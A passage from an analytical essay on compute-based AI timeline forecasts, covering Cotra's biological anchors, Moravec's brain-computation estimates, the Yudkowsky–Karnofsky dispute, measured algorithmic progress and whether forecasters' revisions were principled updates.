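But those requirements are based on the algorithms of 2020. A fairer comparison uses effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, one FLOP at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 1,300 in mid-2020, and the largest training run is equivalent to about 10³⁰ mid-2020 FLOP. By this measure, developers passed even the adjusted lifetime anchor in late 2024 and have reached about a tenth of the short-horizon anchor.

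Cotra, however, expected algorithms to halve the lifetime anchor's requirement only every 3.5 years. At that rate, the largest run of 2026 is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still below 10²⁸. Whether AI has crossed the adjusted lifetime anchor therefore depends on how fast algorithms have improved.

If effective compute keeps growing at the faster rate, it will reach the short-horizon anchor in late 2027, the genome anchor in 2030, the medium-horizon anchor in 2031, the long-horizon anchor in 2034 and the evolution anchor in 2037.

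### The dates move earlier

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her first revision, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given it only 15% by 2036. Her median moved from 2050 to about 2040. An abstract of the update lists three reasons: a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a better chance that short-horizon training will be enough, and faster progress than she had expected.

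The lower bar accounts for part of the ten-year change, which complicates the comparison. The shift towards short horizons is a real change of view about how much computation is needed. It moves probability from anchors around 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ to one around 10³¹, which brings the date forward even if computing grows at the same rate.

Readers raised two further problems in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. One reader asked whether Cotra still thought algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, when newer data suggested about one year. Others pointed to DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. At roughly 30 examples per parameter, Cotra's brain-sized network would need about 400 times as much data as she had assumed.

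That finding alone would delay the horizon anchors. But it also showed that a smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on enough data. Brains can't easily get more data, since that would take a longer life, so they may be much larger than an artificial network with the same abilities needs to be. The finding could therefore raise or lower the computation required.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published a revised model in 2023. He accounted for AI systems that fall short of transformative AI but can still speed up the research that leads to it. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

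The 2040 and 2043 dates are not independent evidence. An index of Alexander's blog, *Ajeya Cotra*, quotes him as writing that Cotra changed her estimate partly because Davidson's framework convinced her. She could have read it well before publication. An engineer on Davidson's project recalled in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the basic model existed by December 2021.

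Cotra later gave shorter estimates for different milestones. In a 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, her median was 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40. Their estimates differed this much even though all three had spent hundreds of hours on the question and shared an interest in computing trends.

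### The 2025 report card

John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with what happened between 2020 and 2025, using Epoch AI's data. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Davidson and Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

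Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of chips. They left out the growing length of training runs, so physical computation grew somewhat faster than they expected. Their largest error was assuming algorithmic progress of about 1.3-fold a year, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

The medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that gap in about 20 years, by 2040, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in less than 11, by 2031. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 2032, which supports Alexander's claim that one parameter caused most of the error.

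The same check shows that 3.6 does not fully describe Cotra's original forecast, which had a median in the 2050s. She expected growth to slow after 2025, and the later rates in Epoch AI's summary multiply to only about 2.4 to 2.6 a year. She also capped how much algorithms could ever improve, with a limit of a hundredfold gain by 2100 for the short-horizon anchor. If algorithms had improved threefold a year, they would have reached that limit by late 2024.

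Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation a network needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could optimise for it directly as researchers had for image benchmarks. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

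Her cautious adjustment explains roughly a third of the shortfall, and her reliance on image classification explains the rest. Even if she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her rate would have been little more than half of the 3.0 that Epoch AI later found. Alexander explains that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more is left to discover, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

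Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had identified a related weakness in 2022. Cotra gave a wide distribution for the computation needed, but single values for how fast computing prices fell and algorithms improved. Her model therefore understated the chance that transformative AI would arrive early, giving it a probability of only about 8% by 2030.

The report card is less useful for judging Davidson's addition. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out AI's contribution to research. That contribution may matter a great deal in the years ahead, but it can't explain most of the error up to 2025. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that this kind of self-improvement had still barely begun to have effects.

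### Was the requirement sound?

Alexander concludes that Cotra had a good method and one badly wrong input. Critics of his retrospective answered that the method itself was unsound, because nobody had grounds for the requirement at the centre of it. (Yudkowsky had made the broader case against biological anchors in 2021.)

The critics argued that if you multiply five quantities, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This method fails if one of the quantities has no connection to the answer. They thought this was true of the computation in nematodes' brains, which seemed irrelevant to how a developer would build an AI. They also argued that averaging several anchors helps only if each is a reasonable estimate on its own.

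Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. If Cotra had kept only the medium-horizon anchor, her dates would hardly have changed. This answers the complaint about nematodes well, but it also means that the median depends heavily on one anchor and gets little independent support from the other five.

He also claims that the anchor based on seconds is already ruled out, since models can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not human-level. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model must go through before a developer can judge a change during training. A model that trained mostly by predicting the next word and then learned to do day-long tasks would support her short-horizon anchor.

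The critics also complain that a forecast based on training runs would miss new developments such as reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer after training. Alexander accepts that these models caused a change of pace in 2024, but considers it small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude the forecast has to cover.

Kokotajlo has pointed out that a forecaster can also reach 2030 by changing only the requirement, so it is hard to tell from the date alone which of Cotra's inputs was wrong. If effective compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3, a requirement of about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would give a date of 2030. At the measured rate, though, developers would have reached that requirement in 2025, so anyone who accepts both corrections should have expected transformative AI by about then.

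The absence of human-level AI at the end of 2026 is some evidence that the requirement is higher than 7 × 10²⁸. It does not show that 3 × 10³⁴ is right, because developers are still several years from using that much computation. Crox's 2030 date uses a measured growth rate, but it also relies on a requirement that nobody has tested.

### Replacing the brain with measurements of AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, now predicts when AI will become an "Automated Coder" instead of using the brain to set the compute requirement. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

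The group's model still counts effective compute. At first, the forecasters estimated how much an Automated Coder would require by extrapolating METR's task lengths, but they had trouble deciding what length would be enough and disagreed about whether the trend was speeding up. Later in 2026 they added the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They give uplift the most weight.

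A simplified version of the uplift forecast uses the same arithmetic as Moravec's. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers already worked twice as fast as normal, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

This calculation is very sensitive to the starting point. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. From there, the gain would have to double almost nine times, which would take about 44 months. Forecasters can at least measure uplift again every few months, but they rely on surveys of AI company employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

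Kokotajlo found it reassuring that his estimates from task length, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The estimates are not fully independent, since he chose the inputs for each and all three rely on measures of progress in the same AI systems. The group also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation would not be evidence against its forecasts.

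## Why did the capability not arrive with the hardware?

Supercomputers passed Moravec's two estimates for the whole brain in 2002 and 2005, and more than twenty years later there is still no human-level AI. Writers have offered four main explanations: researchers lacked the right ideas, they couldn't get access to the machines, producing a mind takes far more computation than running one, or the brain does more computing than Moravec thought. Missing ideas and the computation needed for training probably explain most of the lag. The two are closely connected because developers use training to make up for not knowing how to write an intelligent program themselves.

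### McCarthy's test

Long before any machine crossed a compute threshold, Moravec's adviser, McCarthy, argued that AI was missing ideas. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec was asking for.

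In 2008, supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a billion times the power of a PDP-10. Nobody has since reached human-level AI with the methods of 1976, so McCarthy's doubt has held up, though it was cautious and hard to refute. His claim about existing computers remains untested because nobody has written the program.

McCarthy also saw a way to test Moravec's position without waiting for better hardware. By Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one operation on a million-point image, and a full analysis took about 1,000 operations, so analyzing one image would take 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours. A newer processor, the KL-10, would take about nine hours. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, but slowly. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times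 that much computer time.

If speed had been the only thing missing, someone could have written a vision program that gave the right answer but took too long to be useful. Nobody had such a program in 1976, so the software was missing too. However, slow computers may have been one reason the ideas were missing, because a programmer who waits nine hours for each result can't try many ideas. Moravec had complained of this problem.

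### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

Moravec blamed the lag on the slow computers that AI researchers used from 1960 to 1990. Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson argued, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that before 1990 nobody in AI had a machine much faster than the ones he described.

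Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money. All the funding the field had received over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have multiplied the computing power of those sites by 100, putting them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the plan would still have been worthwhile by Moravec's logic, because the remaining researchers would each have had ten times as much computing power, a gain of more than three years if power doubled annually.

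Moravec then worked out the trade-off in the simple model he had used to estimate that AI was about twenty years away. The model assumes that a researcher and a basic workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and that the project needs 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which full AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
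| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

In these figures, the project redistributes only the money for computers. If it also spent the saved salaries on computing, each of the ten researchers would have about 200 times the basic amount, and AI would arrive in about year 12.

Moravec didn't believe that ten researchers could make all the necessary discoveries in time. He expected AI to come from trial and error, with many small contributions and some luck, and wrote that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." Hanson replied that the model needed to specify how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depended on people and machines. If adding workers had no disadvantage, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

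Moravec's model also limits how much of the lag he could attribute to lack of access. A hundredfold increase in computing power takes only six or seven years if power doubles annually, and about thirteen if it doubles every two years. By 2009 a laboratory could afford enough graphics cards to match Moravec's 1998 estimate. Researchers then made rapid progress with neural networks on such cards, so access mattered, but human-level AI did not follow. Today AI companies own some of the world's largest computing installations, so lack of access can't explain why human-level AI is still missing.

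Hanson's more damaging question was whether faster computers would help with problems limited by how much a program knows. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge instead. Moravec answered that human intuition is mostly unconscious and requires "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as fast hardware. Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up acquiring that knowledge.

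Moravec conceded that a sudden, extreme increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for the experiments and data. In the end, developers got much of the knowledge from text that people had put online for other reasons. They could use it only once they had a method that learned from huge amounts of text and enough computing power to run it.

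### Running a model and training one

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish the figures needed to compare the cost of running a model with the cost of training it. One example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each active parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

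2 × 37 × 10⁹ = 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.

At 50 tokens per second, much faster than most people read, this comes to 3.7 × 10¹² operations per second. That is about 37% of Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain, 10¹³, and 3.7% of his 1998 estimate, 10¹⁴. The model would have to write 135 tokens per second to match the 1988 estimate and 1,350 to match the 1998 one. The formula leaves out the work of referring back to earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation.

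Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was about

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With the same amount of computation, the finished model could write at 50 tokens per second for 28,000 years.

By these figures, Blue Gene/L, which passed Moravec's 1998 estimate in 2005, could have done the arithmetic for about 3,800 tokens per second, but training the model would have taken it about 370 years. To finish in 100 days, a machine would need to run at 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a speed that supercomputers reached between 2018 and 2022. For a model of this kind, the hardware for training therefore arrived about fifteen years after the hardware for running it. The comparison is rough because the supercomputer speeds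 are for 64-bit numbers and DeepSeek used shorter ones. It also assumes the methods of 2024, and with those of 2005 nobody could have trained such a model at any realistic cost.

DeepSeek-V3 can hold a conversation, write computer programs and explain scientific ideas, so a machine can do much of what people do with their minds using less computation than Moravec allowed. But it isn't human-level AI, and it doesn't control a body. More capable models may need more computation per token, and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V3 makes Moravec's figure more plausible as an estimate of the computation needed to run a mind, but it doesn't show that 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations per second is enough for everything a mind does.

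Moravec's $1,000 machine would probably also have had too little memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses a small fraction of its parameters at a time but has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, storing them takes at least nine Nvidia H100 chips, whose combined peak speed is about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A single conversation uses less than a two-thousandth of that speed, which is one reason companies serve many users at once from the same chips.

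The compute needed for training is a good explanation for why today's kind of AI arrived so long after the early crossings, though it is hard to blame Moravec for leaving it out. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* points out that when he was writing *Mind Children*, AI researchers mostly wrote programs and ran them, without a huge training phase. They could train neural networks only a few layers deep. Yudkowsky also observes that training large networks saves programmers' labour and, more importantly, reduces how much they need to know. If someone had known how to write the finished program directly, it would not have needed training, so the large amount of compute used for training is partly a consequence of missing ideas.

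### Was the brain estimate too low?

If the brain performs far more computation than Moravec thought, computers did not really match it in 2002 or 2005. But supercomputers passed the top of Carlsmith's plausible range in 2018, and LineShine is now more than twenty times faster than the top of that range. An underestimate could explain the whole lag only if the brain needs more computing power than LineShine has. It could still explain the lag for forecasts about $1,000 computers, since $1,000 has only recently begun to buy 10¹⁴ operations per second.

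Simpler animals offer another test. If engineers could easily find the right program once they had as much computing power as a brain, they should have succeeded with small brains before large ones. In the part of Yudkowsky's dialogue set in 1988, he objects that the supercomputers of the time should already have come closer to matching the agility and vision of spiders. A spider's brain is so much smaller than a human's that even a hundredfold error in Moravec's estimate would probably not explain why they hadn't. The failure to match spiders is therefore better evidence that engineers lacked the right programs than that they lacked the hardware.

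### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's argument against the whole method has five steps:

1. The date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a builder needs at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters have a usable graph only for the hardware.
3. The brain can't supply the missing information, because brains and AI systems use computation too differently.
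4. Knowledge accumulates, so the amount of hardware needed falls over time, sometimes sharply when researchers find a new approach.
5. A forecast that combines the brain's computation with today's methods therefore says very little about the date, and is more likely to be too late than too early.

Yudkowsky supports the third step with an analogy to energy use. The human brain uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and computers use energy very differently. Neurons pump ions across membranes, while chips switch transistors. People know much less about how a brain and a future AI would each use computation, and Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance gives no reason to expect the two amounts to be similar.

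Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously under certain conditions. There would have to be a sensible way to exclude wasted power, and no better measure available. AI would have to improve steadily as its useful power increased. It should also have become roughly as capable as an insect at about the power an insect uses, and have begun to succeed at vision and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's power use. He thought computation met conditions like these and power did not.

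Karnofsky's reply is much stronger for 2020 than for 2005. Yudkowsky recalls that the 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 separate models. Training one larger model was not an obvious alternative, because there was no standard way at the time to use far more computation on a problem and get much better results. The best single explanation for the lag is probably that when supercomputers reached brain-like speeds, researchers did not yet have a general method that could make use of them.

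In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on David Schneider-Joseph's more specific objection to using biology in place of knowledge about AI. Cotra estimated the efficiency of machines relative to brains using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, even though AI methods changed enormously over that time. They may show how human engineering generally compares with nature, but they provide little information about the algorithms of 2020.

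### Hardware or ideas?

*Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute, reprints a reply in which Carl Shulman argued that hardware deserved most of a forecaster's attention because it had changed the most. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers improve software, since they can run more experiments and use methods that work well only at large scale.

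One weakness in this argument is that labour produces new ideas, which accumulate. A constant number of researchers would still know more every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean that ideas contributed little. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the old methods could match the new ones with more computing power, and whether any realistic amount could make a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

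Mark Xu answered that each method has a range in which extra computing power improves it, beyond which the improvements become very small. On this view, a new method is valuable mainly because it lets researchers make good use of more hardware. This fits the history well, but it makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and methods, because the hardware would have been of little use without the new method, which might itself have shown little advantage on the old hardware.

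Whether hardware or software looks more important to progress in computer chess depends on the level of play being compared. A modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, whereas modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore looks much more important at the 1995 level. Software looks more important at the 2015 level, because the old programs could hardly have reached it on any amount of hardware.

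Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for language models. If better algorithms halve the necessary computation only every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, then researchers using no techniques from after 2017 should match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation. He thought this was implausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later reported relevant experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time.

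Researchers measured the gain from a newer method as a function of computation. If the older method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the newer one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). In experiments with small networks, the Transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extending the trend, the researchers estimated a gain of about 77 times at the scale of 2017 training runs.

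The figure of 77 strongly supports Yudkowsky's doubts about Cotra's rate, since it is far more than two. The exact figure is uncertain because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The results also support Xu's account, because the newer design's advantage grew with scale. A researcher who had invented the Transformer in the 1990s might have seen only a modest improvement and moved on.

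Gundlach and colleagues estimated, from the progress they could reconstruct, that language-model training in 2023 was about 3,360 times as efficient as it had been with the LSTM. Two changes in method, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes they tested or took from earlier studies together added a factor of less than three. The two main changes mattered mainly to developers who could afford very large training runs.

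Shulman was probably right that hardware made the larger measurable contribution. According to earlier research that Gundlach and colleagues cite, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly a decade, while better algorithms contributed a little more than four. But these figures cover only the period after neural networks had begun to work well, so we can't infer from them that hardware was also the main obstacle in 2002 or 2005.

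### What has the progress since 2020 settled?

Karnofsky's main objection was that Yudkowsky had misread Cotra's forecast. He quoted her report to show that she did not assume developers would build transformative AI with 2020 methods. She reasoned that once someone could afford to build it by one known method, somebody would plausibly build it by that method or a cheaper one, which would make her dates a soft upper bound on when it arrives.

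Cotra thought the model's dates might be too early in the short term, because data, safety testing or regulation could hold developers back, and too late in the long term, because someone would probably have found another route. After weighing both, she used the result as a rough central estimate.

An upper bound of this kind depends on the known route working at all. Yudkowsky doubted it would. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design probably would work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation.

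The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. AI systems have improved far beyond GPT-4, especially at long tasks. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that developers have also changed how they train models, and that nobody has trained a network with as many parameters as Cotra's brain-sized one. But most of the changes have built on large neural networks instead of replacing them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that there has been no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected.

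Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time. In 2021 he cited it as an example of how methods might change. He did not expect it to lead anywhere, though he added that he wouldn't draw attention to a technique he thought promising. DeepSeek-V3 uses it, so only about one in eighteen of the model's parameters is active for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the technique makes training about twice as efficient. That gain is useful but too small to overturn a forecast like Cotra's by itself.

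His conclusion about the direction of Cotra's error has held up much better. She has moved her dates earlier, and her recent short-term forecasts have also been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reviewed the predictions she had made on 14 January for the year. Her software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative" only weeks after she made them.

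Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can graph knowledge is now only partly true. Researchers have measured how much computation better algorithms save, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Progress can look exponential compared with an LSTM and almost flat compared with a Transformer. If the gains also depend on scale, algorithmic progress would slow whenever training runs stopped growing, and forecasters could not safely extrapolate the trends in computation and algorithms separately.

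We still don't know how the hardware needed for human-level AI depends on knowledge. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's predictions of text, but there is no agreed level of text prediction at which a model becomes human-level. Yudkowsky's strongest objection to Moravec therefore still applies, though forecasters have to guess much less than they did in 1988.

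## Were the revisions principled updates or moved goalposts?

Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Cotra all changed their forecasts, but none of them responded to a missed date by raising a compute requirement. Moravec raised his estimates years before any computer reached the old ones, and Cotra has moved her dates earlier. Changes in what the forecasters were predicting, and in how firmly they meant it, are harder to defend. A different criticism applies to Kurzweil, who kept the same date for AI when the cheap hardware he had forecast failed to arrive.

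### Telling a correction from an excuse

A forecaster who changes a forecast may have learned something or may be protecting a reputation. Outsiders can't see motives, but they can ask five questions about the change itself:

- Evidence: did the forecaster have a reason for the change other than the failure?
- Timing: did the change come before or after a machine crossed the old threshold?
- Risk: does the new forecast predict anything that could soon turn out to be wrong?
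- Warning: did the old forecast say what would change it, and by how much?
- Target: does the new forecast predict the same thing as the old one?

A revision can do badly on one of these and still be right. For example, a forecaster who changes nothing until a threshold passes may be reasoning well, because the failed prediction is new evidence.

The question about risk comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he radically revised Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science, which was that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. But scientists rarely drop a good theory the first time it fails. They usually keep its core and change some other assumption, and Lakatos wanted to know when they are entitled to do this.

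An encyclopedia entry, *Lakatos Imre*, compares two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. When fossils seemed to contradict the creation of the world in 4004 BC, Philip Gosse kept the date and proposed that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them. Both proposals removed the difficulty, but only the astronomers' proposal gave people something to look for. The unknown planet had to be in a particular part of the sky, and astronomers looked there and found Neptune.

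Lakatos called changes like the astronomers' "progressive" and changes like Gosse's "degenerating". In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he requires a new theory to have "corroborated excess empirical content", which means it must predict new facts and some of those predictions must turn out to be true.

The core of a compute forecast is the belief that computing power largely determines when AI arrives. The anchor, the price of the machine and the lag are assumptions that a forecaster can adjust around that core. Raising the anchor from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ only gives the old prediction a later date. A change that saves the forecast without adding a new testable prediction is ad hoc. To be progressive, the change should also predict something that people can check sooner, such as what a robot with a thousandth of the brain's computing power will be able to do.

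### "Just off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts react when their forecasts fail, in work that includes *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. He asked specialists to forecast political events and questioned them again once the outcomes were clear. In 1988, for instance, some experts on the Soviet Union predicted that the Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. In 1988 and 1989, some experts on South Africa expected white minority rule to continue or become harsher.

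Many of those who were wrong barely changed their minds. The Soviet specialists pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. The South Africa specialists said that events would have gone differently without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Tetlock identified five defences of this kind:

1. The conditions attached to the forecast were never met.
2. An outside shock upset a forecast that was otherwise sound.
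3. The predicted event almost happened.
4. The forecast was "just off on timing", and the event is still on its way.
5. Politics is too unpredictable for one failure to count.

Tetlock was careful to say that any of these defences can be true. The coup, for example, might well have succeeded. He was more suspicious of the pattern in how experts used them. The more confident experts had been, the more often they used such defences. Those who relied on them tended to stay as confident as before, while experts who had been wrong and didn't use them lowered their confidence. People who scored high on a need for closure also used the defences most. Tetlock measured this need by asking them to rate eight statements, such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways", on a nine-point scale.

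Experts also applied a double standard to near misses. They readily accepted that history had almost gone another way when the other outcome would have made their forecast correct, but resisted the idea when it threatened their theory.

In his 2005 book, Tetlock compared how much experts revised their beliefs with how much they should have. Experts had estimated beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, uses these estimates to give how much confidence they should lose. When events surprised them, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, lowered their confidence by about 59% of that amount, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, by about 19%, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. If both should have dropped from 80% to 30%,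 the fox would have stopped at about 50% and the hedgehog at about 70%.

AI forecasters can use all five defences. One is to claim that the forecast's conditions were never met, as Moravec did when he explained, correctly, that nobody had funded an Apollo programme for AI. AI forecasters also have less chance to learn from their mistakes than Tetlock's experts, who got their answers within a few years. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, consider quick feedback one of the most important conditions under which experts tend to perform well, and most people who predict a date for AI get none. The crossing of a compute threshold is one of the few results they can learn from before the predicted date.

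### When a date should recede

A forecaster who keeps postponing AI looks evasive, but postponement can be the correct response to waiting. Suppose that a supercomputer has just reached the estimated computing power of a brain. A forecaster gives a 60% probability to the view that the software is easy, so that human-level AI will follow after 5 years on average, and 40% to the view that it is hard and will take 40 years on average. On each view the lag is exponential, which means that the chance of success in the next year is the same however long people have already been trying. The expected wait is

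0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19 years.

Fifteen years then pass without human-level AI. The chance of this was e^(−15/5), or about 5%, if the software is easy, and e^(−15/40), or about 69%, if it is hard. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the easy view is now

(0.6 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.69) ≈ 10%,

and the expected further wait is about 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 40, or roughly 37 years.

| Years since the crossing | Probability that the software is easy | Expected further wait | Expected arrival, counted from the crossing |
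|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 19 years | Year 19 |
| 5 | 38% | 27 years | Year 32 |
| 10 | 21% | 33 years | Year 43 |
| 15 | 10% | 37 years | Year 52 |

Four years before the date forecast for human-level AI, the forecaster pushes that date back by 37 years. The forecaster is still weighing the same two views and has added no excuses, even though the change looks terrible. The date moved because the years that passed without human-level AI have nearly ruled out the optimistic view.

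The calculation does not justify every delay. The expected wait can never exceed 40 years, so a forecaster who revised it to 60 would be relying on a view that was not in the original forecast. Updating correctly also does not make the original forecast a good one. That forecast gave a 30% chance of fifteen years without human-level AI, while a rival who was certain that the software was hard gave 69%. The result should therefore raise the rival's credibility relative to the original forecaster's by a factor of more than two.

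The example also leaves out all evidence except the passage of time. A forecaster who sees AI improve quickly during those fifteen years may have good reason to move the date earlier instead.

### When a threshold fails

Forecasters change their view of the lag as they wait. Crossing the threshold can also change their estimate of the computing power needed, though usually by less.

Suppose that a forecaster's best guess for the requirement is 10¹³ operations per second, with a normal distribution (a bell curve) over the exponent and a standard deviation of one. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the true requirement is between 10¹² and 10¹⁴. A machine then reaches 10¹³ and no human-level AI appears. If the forecaster was sure that enough computing power would produce AI at once, the lower half of the curve is now impossible. The mean of the upper half is

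13 + √(2/π) ≈ 13.8,

so the estimate rises to 10¹³·⁸, or about 6 × 10¹³. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, that delays the date by four years.

Further failures move the estimate to about 10¹⁴·⁵ when 10¹⁴ fails and 10¹⁵·⁴ when 10¹⁵ fails. The gap between the failed threshold and the new estimate shrinks from 0.8 of an order of magnitude to 0.5 and then 0.4. A forecaster who keeps this curve should therefore expect a shorter wait for AI after each failure, even as the curve becomes harder to believe. Under the curve, the chance that the requirement was above 10¹⁵ was only 2%, and the chance that it was above 10¹⁸, which supercomputers passed in 2022, was about one in 3.5 million. Raising the anchor a little further would not be sensible then, because either the original range was much too narrow or something other than computing power was missing.

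Removing the whole lower half also goes too far if the software might lag behind the hardware. If the forecaster had thought there was an even chance that human-level AI would still be missing when the hardware was good enough, the lower half would keep a third of the total probability, and the estimate would rise only to about 10¹³·³. The right response to a crossing depends on what the forecaster believed about the lag beforehand, and most early forecasters did not state this precisely enough for anyone to calculate that response.

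### Moravec changed his estimates first

Moravec's move from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ is close to the revision the calculation gives when 10¹³ has failed, but the dates rule out that failure as his reason for making it.

| Change | When the forecaster made it | When a machine or training run passed the older figure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹² to 10¹³ | By 1988 | December 1996 | At least 8 years before |
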